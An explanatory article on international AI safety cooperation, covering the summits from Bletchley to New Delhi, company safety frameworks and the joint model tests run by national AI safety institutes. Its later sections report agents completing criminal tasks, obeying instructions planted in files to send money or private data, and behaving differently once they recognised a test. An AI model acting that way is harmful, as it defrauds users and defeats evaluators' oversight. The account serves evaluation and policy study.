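# International cooperation on AI safety: safety institutes, regional bodies, summits and the part of middle-sized countries

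## How countries set expectations for AI without a world regulator

International cooperation on AI safety is the effort of governments to agree on how developers should test the most capable artificial intelligence systems, report on them and keep them under human control. It began in earnest in November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. Three years later, no international body can license an AI model, inspect one on demand or order a company to withdraw it. Scholars have often proposed such a body, frequently modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. But according to the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) in *Architecture Without an Architect*, when United Nations members discussed the idea in 2024, they had little interest in anything ambitious and even less money to fund it.

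Without a world regulator, governments have set expectations for AI through declarations, shared tests, company promises and a few laws. Most of these governments have no leading AI developer in their country, so it is unclear what, if anything, they can contribute.

### Frontier AI and who gets to look at it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which can write software, analyse images and carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), written for the Chinese-hosted World Internet Conference, defines it by capability and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power. That is sensible, because developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and a threshold based on training compute would miss that gain.

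Few countries can build a frontier AI model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that building one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the largest training runs will cost over a billion by 2027 if costs keep growing about 3.5-fold a year. Nearly two thirds of the models that the research group Epoch AI rated "notable" in 2024 came from the United States, and about a quarter came from China. Because "notable" also includes much-cited or historically interesting models, development of the most advanced models is probably even more concentrated.

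Many more countries use AI models than can build them. A hospital in one country and a bank in another may both depend on the same American model, so a single flaw affects both, and neither government had a say in how the developer tested it. A state that sets strict rules alone may also see firms move to a country with laxer ones, which is known as regulatory arbitrage. These are the usual reasons for countries to act together. Bengio and colleagues note that states that coordinate also give up some sovereignty, try fewer kinds of rules and can spend years negotiating. They leave open where coordination is worth these drawbacks.

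Outsiders who want to inspect a model mostly don't know what its developers know about the training data, what went wrong during training and how the model did on internal tests. The leading companies also keep stronger systems in-house than the ones they sell. Companies decide case by case who else may examine a model, as the London think tank RUSI observes in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

Other states can do little about this, as events in 2026 showed. In May, Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that the European Union, despite its regulatory power, had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, and the company switched both off for every customer, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access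 to Claude Fable 5*. Delegates at a meeting in Seoul asked to be informed earlier if this happened again, Yoo (2026) wrote in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*. The US government later lifted the controls. Yet by September even Britain's state testing body reportedly had no access to Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

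### Norms, soft law and binding instruments

A norm is a shared expectation of how states or companies should behave, whether or not any law enforces it. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), the standard account, stresses that norms carry a sense of "ought", so those who break one draw disapproval and tend to offer reasons. Its example is the United States, which refused to join the ban on landmines but, because there was a norm against them, kept explaining why it needed them in Korea.

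Soft law consists of written expectations that carry no legal obligation, such as declarations, codes and sets of commitments. Examples include the Bletchley Declaration and the recommendation on the ethics of AI that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted in 2021. A binding instrument is a treaty or law that creates legal duties for those it covers, such as the EU's AI Act or, for the states that ratify it, the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention.

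Nearly all global commitments on AI so far are non-binding. Chesterman does not consider that a failure in itself. Human rights norms developed in the twentieth century partly because their drafters deliberately sought wide participation before deep obligations. But AI governance has also lacked wide participation. According to a 2024 UN estimate, only the G7 countries were party to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, and about a hundred states were party to none.

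Soft law between states is also hard to extend to companies. In the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, governments committed to bringing their digital laws into line with human rights, but the compact only "calls on" technology companies to respect those rights.

### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, a few committed people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade some governments to adopt a new standard. One such person was the Geneva banker Henry Dunant, who came away from the battle of Solferino in 1859 determined that armies should spare the wounded and those who treat them. He helped found what became the Red Cross, and his circle had to persuade commanders not to treat captured medics and supplies as spoils of war.

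Once enough states have accepted the norm, a cascade begins and others follow quickly, often with no pressure at home, because their leaders want to belong and to look respectable. By May 1997, about 60 states, roughly a third of the world's total, supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines. That December, more than 120 signed the treaty.

At the third stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm. Campaigners for women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to win the vote in twenty states. About 48 more states followed within two decades, and today hardly anyone debates whether women should vote. Not every norm gets this far. Many of the suffrage campaigners also fought for temperance, which never caught on in the same way.

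Finnemore and Sikkink found that a norm cascade rarely starts before a third of states have adopted the norm, though they admit to having no theory of why. A third of the UN's 193 members is about 64, more than double the number of countries at Bletchley. It also matters which states join. A state is "critical" if the norm would miss its purpose without it. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because they made mines, while countries that neither made nor used them were not. The ban spread even though the United States stayed out. The political scientist Petrova argues that opposition from the great military powers can even help a new norm take off.

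This pattern will probably not repeat with AI. If the norm concerns how companies train frontier models, the United States and China are critical and most other countries are not. If it concerns which models companies may sell or how people may use them, any state with a large market can withhold access to it. The theory is also mostly about states, whereas a handful of firms decide what to build, with what safeguards and when to release it. Finnemore and Sikkink mention one exception that fits AI fairly well, in which environmental campaigners lobbied McDonald's directly over its sandwich boxes.

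### From a declaration to a law, and where it sticks

A declaration can state in one sentence that developers should test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Engineers and officials then have to turn that expectation into a technical standard that specifies which abilities to test for, how to measure them and what result should delay a release, and someone has to run the test. A government can then make a satisfactory result a condition of purchase, which affects every company that wants public contracts and requires no new law. Finally, a legislature can make testing a legal duty, with penalties. The order of these steps varies, and a norm can spread widely before anyone writes it into a rule.

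The process can stall at any stage, sometimes as early as defining terms. A UN group of experts on autonomous weapons has met every year since 2017, and Chesterman blames its slow progress largely on arguments over terms such as "meaningful human control". Measurement is also difficult. Bengio and colleagues report that many benchmarks fail to capture the ability they claim to measure, and that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test that finds no problems may mean little. Testing also requires access to the model, which a company or its government can refuse.

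Governments can also use their purchasing power to press companies to loosen AI safeguards. Early in 2026 the US government wanted Anthropic to permit every lawful defence use of its models. The company would not drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government cut ties and declared it a national security risk, as Global Partners Digital recounts in *The AI Governance Void* (2026). Legislation usually takes years, while the models change from month to month.

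Qiao and colleagues rated the progress of 24 countries on 22 indicators, using information public by the end of August 2026. About two thirds had reasonably stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, and more than half had them for laws, policies and ethical rules. Only about a quarter had such arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and about a fifth had them for controlling what a deployed system may do. Fewer than 30% had a settled way to warn other countries of a risk or to rehearse a joint response. These countries have made much more progress in writing rules than in setting up ways to find out whether the rules are followed. These rough ratings rest on what governments publish, and 13 of the 24 countries are rich, so the world as a whole is probably further behind.

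Incident reporting may be the easiest of these gaps to close. On the margins of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Global Partners Digital heard ideas for a narrower agenda, including incident reporting, clearer red lines and guidelines on transparency.

### Testing without regulating

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks. Britain set up the first in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) says the institute will evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies and researchers. It argues that only a government can run some of the tests, because judging whether a model endangers national security takes very sensitive knowledge.

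The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, was set up as "not a regulator". It would have no responsibility for release decisions and would not certify any system as safe, since an evaluation may miss part of what a model can do. The institute describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of AI. It belongs to an international network of ten such bodies.

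A regulator can demand documents, block a release or fine a company. An institute on the British model can only test AI models and report what it finds. Its findings can still be valuable if the developer fixes a flaw before release or a minister learns of a danger in time. But a company can ignore findings it dislikes, or withhold its model from testing altogether.

### Two states, a few, a region or everyone

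Governments cooperate on AI through bodies of very different sizes, and what a body can produce depends largely on how it makes decisions.

| Kind of body | Who sits in it | How it decides | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | Two governments or their agencies | Each side signs only what it accepts | UK–Germany statement on advanced AI safety, June 2026 |
| Minilateral | A small group of chosen states | Usually by consensus, without a treaty | The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework for AI companies |
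| Regional | States of one part of the world | The EU can pass binding law by majority; ASEAN, in Southeast Asia, works by consensus | The EU's AI Act |
| Universal | Any state | In the UN General Assembly each state has one vote, and resolutions mostly recommend | The Global Digital Compact |

Some bodies don't fit neatly into any of the rows. The World AI Cooperation Organization, for example, was founded in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 members, although its name suggests a worldwide body.

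Small groups of countries can act without waiting for the most reluctant members of a universal body, but countries outside the group may not follow rules they had no part in writing. *The Middle Power Moment* (Patrick, 2026) cites the Financial Action Task Force as an encouraging precedent. The task force began as a G7 initiative against money laundering and now has forty members. The International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council have endorsed its standards, including its distinction between cooperating and non-cooperating jurisdictions. Patrick also warns that such clubs can weaken the treaty-based organisations they bypass, or harden into rival blocs.

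### Middle powers, and four questions

A middle power is a state that has diplomatic, scientific or economic influence but cannot set global terms alone. In AI, the phrase usually covers any such state other than the United States and China. The idea goes back to the sixteenth-century Italian writer Giovanni Botero, who placed a middle rank of states between the great and the small. Australian and Canadian diplomats revived it after the Second World War. Interest has grown again over the past decade, and a speech by Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, at Davos in January 2026 increased it further.

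Patrick finds no agreed definition or list of middle powers. The Global Summitry Project's *Middle Powers and Middle Power Diplomacy* sets out the Indonesian diplomat Dino Patti Djalal's test, which looks for countries in the middle in size, weight and ambition. Several obvious candidates might refuse the label. India expects to become a great power, Brazil prefers "major" or "emerging", and France and Britain used to be great powers and still hold permanent seats on the Security Council.

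Part of the disagreement over the term "middle power" is about how these countries behave. The term once implied a good international citizen. Higgott (2026) argues that this picture was always overstated and is now out of date, because today's middle powers hedge between the great powers issue by issue. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, writes of "technological swing states". Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, speaks of "non-great powers" and looks at what each supplies, such as the machines from the Dutch firm ASML that are needed to make advanced AI chips. Each label implies a different source of influence. A good citizen persuades, a swing state bargains over its alignment, and a supplier can withhold its products. Liu and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) both conclude that these countries cannot match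 the two leaders across the whole of AI and should not try to act alone.

The same four questions apply to a memorandum between two testing institutes and a treaty among forty states. The first is what the parties agreed, and whether the wording is exact enough for anyone to notice a breach. The second is who was absent, especially among the countries and companies that build frontier models. The third is what mechanism could change behaviour, such as a test result that a developer acts on, a contract, a fine, or the discomfort of having to explain oneself. The fourth is what changed, which is the hardest to answer because companies may do under an agreement what they had planned to do anyway, and because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, patchy incident reporting and monitoring leave little evidence of how well present precautions work.

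## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments held four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. No permanent organisation runs them. Each host chooses the title, invites the guests and drafts the closing text, and can drop the previous host's priorities. Over the four meetings, the number of signatories grew, while the texts dealt less and less with the dangers of frontier models.

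### Bletchley Park: agreement on the problem

Britain called the first summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The narrow agenda covered misuse of the most capable models, loss of control over them, and harm to society. The government also encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies before the meeting, as it explained in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*.

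Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States, China, Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. New Zealand joined a year later. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) states that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. It expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and gives developers of the most powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety testing.

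The governments committed themselves to little. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, which led to the International AI Safety Report, and to develop domestic policies that "may differ based on national circumstances". They did no more than "encourage" developers to be open about their plans for measuring and limiting dangerous capabilities. It is hard to see how a government could breach this text. Its value was that the United States and China both signed the same description of the problem.

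A smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, met on the second day to discuss testing with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the French developer Mistral, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Four major developers agreed at the summit to let outsiders test their models before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet given Britain's new institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

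### Seoul: a promise with a deadline

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. They kept safety on the agenda and added innovation and inclusivity. The same ten countries and the EU that had discussed testing at Bletchley issued the leaders' declaration (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Some governments also signed a Statement of Intent to link their safety institutes in a network.

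Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then agreed on the more specific goal of working out shared risk thresholds for frontier AI before the next summit, and identifying when a model's abilities could pose a severe risk, for example by helping someone acquire chemical or biological weapons. *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, notes that China did not sign this statement either.

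Sixteen companies went further than the governments by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. According to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policies (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), each company promised to assess a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Each also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company could reduce it, to explain how it had chosen them, and to give examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk.

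Each company would also set out in advance what it would do if a model reached a threshold. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring the risk back down. Each would publish all this in a safety framework by the next summit, in France. They also agreed that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model had crossed a threshold.

A company could visibly break this promise, which sets it apart from the Bletchley Declaration. But the promise leaves companies a good deal of freedom. They choose their own thresholds, with input from their home governments only "as appropriate". They can withhold commercially sensitive details from the public and change their approach later if they publish their reasons. Nobody can fine them for missing the deadline.

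### Who kept the Seoul promise

Before the Seoul summit, only three of the sixteen companies had detailed policies of this kind, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR counted twelve companies with such policies. By then the commitments had twenty signatories, because Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had joined just before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks what each of them has published.

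| What the company published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A framework that predates Seoul | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| A framework after Seoul | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| A related document, but no framework for severe risks from frontier models | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

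Mistral's lack of a framework is the most striking, since the deadline was the summit in Paris, where the company is based. In mid-2026 Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Two other leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed the commitments.

Some of the companies that published a framework still fell short of what they had promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen signatories in February 2025 and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six got an F, and Anthropic got the best grade, a B-. The ten included Meta and xAI, both of which METR lists as having published a framework.

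The research group SaferAI carried out a more detailed audit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian company, came last with 8%.

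These scores look worse than they are because the researchers deliberately chose a demanding benchmark. They also graded companies' written promises, and staff may do more or less than their company promises. Still, a company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 51%, so most could improve a lot without inventing anything. SaferAI had helped G42, an Abu Dhabi company, write its framework, which came third.

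The companies did fairly well on procedure. Nine of the twelve scored at least 50% for defining how they decide whether to proceed with a model. But all scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept in terms that an outsider could verify. The Seoul text allows this, because it does not specify who should be able to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

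Some frameworks also became weaker. Google DeepMind had a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research. An earlier version gave the example of doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024, but the next version referred only to "historical rates", which leaves outsiders without a definite benchmark. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities, and in August it published a final framework without them. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes, although the Seoul text requires signatories to explain such changes publicly.

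In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough, and published its reasoning at length. By July, the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which got the lowest grade, told Axios that the method penalises developers who release their models openly for others to adapt. These are reasons to treat the grades with caution, but they matter less for the finding about pause pledges, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions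 of a company's policy.

There is a serious argument for making a pause conditional on what rivals do. If one developer stops and the others carry on, the world may be no safer and the most careful company will have lost its influence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has warned that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company in this way. But if every company sets its standards by what the others do, each one that lowers them gives the rest a reason to follow. In Seoul, each company had promised not to deploy a model whose risks it could not control, whatever its competitors did.

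### Paris: from safety to action

France co-chaired the third summit, the AI Action Summit, with India on 10 and 11 February 2025. It aimed to establish "scientific foundations, solutions and standards for more sustainable AI" in the public interest, according to the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit*. People from more than 100 countries took part.

The AI Action Summit's closing text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), reflects this wider aim. The signatories wanted to give more countries access to AI and prevent a few firms from dominating the market. They also discussed the effects of AI on jobs and the environment. They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety and noted the companies' commitments, but they did not adopt the shared risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to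 have ready by then.

Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the declaration at the Paris summit, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). A few days later, TechCentral.ie's *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025) put the count at 61. The United States and Britain did not sign.

Britain, which had started the summits, said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. The United States seems to have objected for almost the opposite reason, as its new administration wanted less regulation of AI. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive rules could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A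 stronger text on security might have won over Britain, but probably not the United States.

Critics of the Paris summit included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called it a "missed opportunity" and asked for more urgency because the technology was advancing so fast. But the French approach had some merit, because few governments have a frontier developer to supervise, and a meeting solely about the dangers of frontier models gives the others little to do. Access, jobs and market power concern all governments, which probably helps to explain why Paris attracted more than twice as many signatories as Bletchley.

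Because of the change, the summits no longer served as deadlines. In Seoul, companies and ministers had both promised to bring something specific to the next meeting. The companies at least produced documents, but the ministers' promise lapsed, and the Paris summit did not set a comparable task for New Delhi.

### New Delhi: from action to impact

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the first of the series in a developing country. The summit focused on spreading AI's benefits, above all on access for countries that had so far had little say. More than eighty countries endorsed the closing declaration, including China as well as the United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign in Paris. The declaration called for secure and trustworthy AI, but it relied on voluntary initiatives and placed no obligations on the companies that build frontier models.

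In New Delhi, several AI developers voluntarily agreed to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve the testing of their models in more languages. Both commitments could be useful, especially in countries where few people speak English. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may well answer it in a language its developer has hardly tested. But the commitments include no thresholds or conditions under which a company would withhold a model, so they don't build on what companies promised in Seoul.

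Global Partners Digital, which took part in the New Delhi summit, found that the official schedule and side events together covered virtually every AI topic, and thought the discussions were too fragmented to build a coalition around any one topic. It also felt that the Indian hosts were visibly close to the technology companies whose investment they wanted.

Some of the most specific discussion of frontier safety took place at side events. At one of them, Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, argued that shared reporting of AI incidents was the most important thing to build now. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), he thought the OECD's work on a common reporting framework could grow into an international centre for responding to incidents. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute,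 wanted the leading laboratories to slow down, but said investors could no longer make them do so because the companies could easily replace any money that one investor withheld.

Governments would have to do very different things under the two proposals. A country without a frontier developer can help run a reporting system by collecting reports of what goes wrong within its borders, but it has much less power to slow down a laboratory in California.

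### Do summits create norms?

The best evidence that the summits influence companies is the rush to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. The number of companies with frameworks rose from three to twelve in the ten months after the Seoul summit, and METR still counted twelve in December 2025. Some of the nine newcomers might have published anyway, since companies had begun to do so in September 2023, before the first summit. But if that trend had simply continued, at least a few more companies would probably have published after the Paris deadline, so the deadline seems to have mattered.

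Legislators in the EU and California then made the frameworks, which companies had promised voluntarily, part of the law. Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to submit a framework to the European Commission's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

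The summits deserve only part of the credit. Anthropic and others had invented the frameworks before governments met in Seoul, and legislators could have copied them directly. Britain and South Korea persuaded companies from several other countries to adopt the practice and set them a deadline. That still helped, because it is easier to require every developer to publish a framework when twelve have already done so than when only three have.

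Another test, drawn from Finnemore and Sikkink's account of norms, is whether those who depart from an expectation feel obliged to give reasons. Anthropic gave reasons when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Google DeepMind and xAI loosened their frameworks without a clear explanation. On this evidence, large American developers now broadly accept that they should publish a safety framework, but not that they should stop work on a dangerous model while their competitors continue, which was the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments.

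Sceptics can also point out that governments signed different texts as the number of signatories rose from 28 at Bletchley to 61 in Paris and more than eighty in New Delhi. The Bletchley text was about catastrophic risks from frontier models, while the New Delhi text was mostly about access and benefits. The New Delhi total is more than a third of UN members, the point at which Finnemore and Sikkink say a norm often takes off, but their theory is about states that adopt the same standard. The United States and China both signed at Bletchley and in New Delhi, but only the United States signed the leaders' text in Seoul, and only China signed in Paris.

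A voluntary promise can do harm if it makes regulation seem unnecessary. The Midas Project warned that companies could improve their reputations by making safety pledges they didn't keep. That danger was greatest before any law referred to the companies' safety frameworks. By mid-2026, as legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approached, five of the leading developers had published fuller versions, according to the Future of Life Institute. This suggests that laws did more than further summits to keep companies working on their frameworks, although some of the new versions still lacked measurable thresholds or independent audits.

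The Swiss government will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Switzerland has no frontier developer, but a host doesn't need one to set a deadline. The Seoul summit worked best where it asked named companies for a specific document by a specific date. The Swiss could do the same for incident reporting, on which most countries have made little progress, by asking each developer to publish before the meeting which failures it will report, to whom and how quickly.

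## The network of AI safety institutes: testing the same model in several countries

In May 2024, governments signed a Statement of Intent in Seoul that gave their technical staff something to work on between summits. Six months later, ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The members have tested AI models together three times, the first shortly before the launch, and have written joint guidance for other testers. In December 2025, they removed the word "safety" from the group's name.

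### Ten members with different jobs

The US government hosted the network's launch on 20 and 21 November 2024 and became its first chair, according to a fact sheet from NIST, the US standards agency (*U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*). The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists four tasks: research on the risks of advanced AI, common practices for testing it, shared ways of interpreting the results, and help for countries at all levels of development to take part. The members "plan" to do these things and may share the results of their national tests "as appropriate", so the statement is as hard to breach as the Bletchley Declaration.

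In *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, published a week later, Hersey (2024) asked whether the cooperation would last. The future of the US institute was in doubt after the presidential election, and Britain seemed to be moving away from requiring developers to submit their models for testing.

Since June 2025 the US institute has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its job is now to help industry write voluntary standards. Britain's institute tests unreleased models, but no law obliges companies to hand them over, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The AI Office represents the EU in the Network. It supervises developers under the AI Act, so it is closer to a regulator. Some members had no institute when the Network began, so its mission statement also refers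 to "government mandated offices".

If these bodies all found the same flaw in a model, the result might be a guideline in Washington, a private conversation with the developer in London and a legal demand in Brussels. Germany decided in June 2026 to set up an institute. Three months later, according to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026), its government still had to decide what should happen when the researchers discover a serious risk.

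| Member | Some of its contributions to the joint work |
|---|---|
| Australia | Ran tests in Mandarin Chinese and on cyberattacks |
| Canada | Graded answers in Cantonese; wrote a paper on what testers should publish |
| European Union | Ran tests on cyberattacks |
| France | Supplied a cyber benchmark; wrote a paper on setting priorities |
| Japan | Co-led the second joint test |
| Kenya | Wrote ten tasks on fraud for the third joint test |
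| Singapore | Co-led all three joint tests |
| South Korea | Studied how a model's size and settings affect its safety |
| United Kingdom | Co-led all three joint tests; coordinator since December 2025 |
| United States | First chair; co-led the first joint test; drafted the guidance on which the Network built |

### Three joint tests

The US, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise as a trial in October and November 2024. Each tested Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could run because its developer, Meta, had published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The institutes used three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. They knew that two of these were too easy to reveal much about the model, but they wanted to compare their own methods, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from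 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (% correct) | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension (F1 score, out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

In mathematics, Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one, although both teams had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The three institutes exchanged their code and the model's answers, and traced the gap to the limit on answer length and the software's rule for picking the final answer out of the text. A length limit can cut a model off before it reaches its result. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. If Singapore had tested the model alone, its staff might never have looked for the error.

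The gaps in reading comprehension scores came from deliberate choices. Britain gave the model basic instructions and no examples, while Singapore added four examples. The Americans told it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining their instructions. Their F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one, was more than nine points above the British score. Both scores are valid. The American score is a better guide to what the model can do when someone works to get the best out of it, and the British score is a better guide to how it responds to a plain request.

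The US institute ran a third benchmark in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute had written all its worked examples in English, and the network's members concluded that they needed native speakers.

They followed this up in the second exercise, presented in Paris in February 2025. Singapore and Japan led the main part. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages, including Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, and gave them to two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. Many of the prompts were requests for help with crimes or breaches of privacy or copyright. Others were jailbreaks, tricks for getting round a model's safeguards.

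In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), one of the two models tested gave an acceptable answer 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Their safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English, except on privacy, where they were weaker in English. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreak attempts safely.

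A third model graded the answers, and native speakers then graded them again. The human and model grades differed on more than 5% of the answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Most often, they differed because the tested model had begun with a warning and then helped anyway, and the grading model had accepted the answer because of the warning. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The tested model listed the practical requirements and recommended a lawyer. The grading model accepted this answer, but the human grader thought it encouraged the user.

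Local knowledge also mattered. Canadian staff graded the Cantonese answers and found that a prompt about *The Waste Land* no longer tested whether a model respects copyright, because T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. A country can do this kind of work without having a frontier developer, and the leading developers may not have anyone who can do it in Telugu or Kiswahili.

Britain led a separate strand on hacking. Mistral Large made ten attempts at each of 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, and at forty harder tasks in English and Korean. This time the members agreed on prompts and software beforehand, which made comparing results faster, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

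The members tested agents in their third exercise, which they published at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. Agents are models that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the half on cyberattacks. The United States attended the meeting, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, but was the only member not listed as a participant in the test.

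In Singapore's half, two agents received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly criminal, such as obtaining a false identity. Others were harmless, but the agent had to read a file or web page containing an instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. A third group left out important information, such as which of two people with the same name should receive a message.

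*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents passed only about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. The scoring accounts for part of the difference from the better results in the second exercise. In some categories, an agent could fail either because it behaved unsafely or because it could not operate its tools, and the pass rate does not separate the two. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong for technical reasons.

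Two other models acted as judges and disagreed with the human graders on about 23% and 28% of the tasks, usually because they were too lenient. For example, when an agent started on a criminal task and then stopped to ask for more details, the humans failed it, but some of the judges passed it.

A few agents also realised the situation was not real. One invented a false identity, used it to apply for a US social security number and added that such simulations should be used responsibly. It is hard to know whether that agent would have refused a real criminal.

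### Why two institutes get different results

In the cyber half of the third exercise, Britain, the EU and Australia wanted to find out which of a tester's choices affect the results. They gave two models hacking puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden string of text, with 79 tasks in an easier set and 40 in a harder one, and changed one setting at a time.

The choice of benchmark affected the results most. With the standard instructions, the models succeeded in 57% and 68% of attempts on the easier benchmark, but only 8% and 11% on the harder one. An institute that reports "hacking ability" without naming the benchmark therefore tells its readers very little.

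Rewording the instructions had no significant effect overall, unlike in the reading test in the first exercise. Taking away a tool had less effect than one might expect, because the agents found ways around it. Without the tool for running programs in Python, a common programming language, they often ran Python from the command line instead. But this took far more work, and on the easier set one model used 120 times as many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). A tester with a tight budget would have stopped many of these attempts early and counted them as failures.

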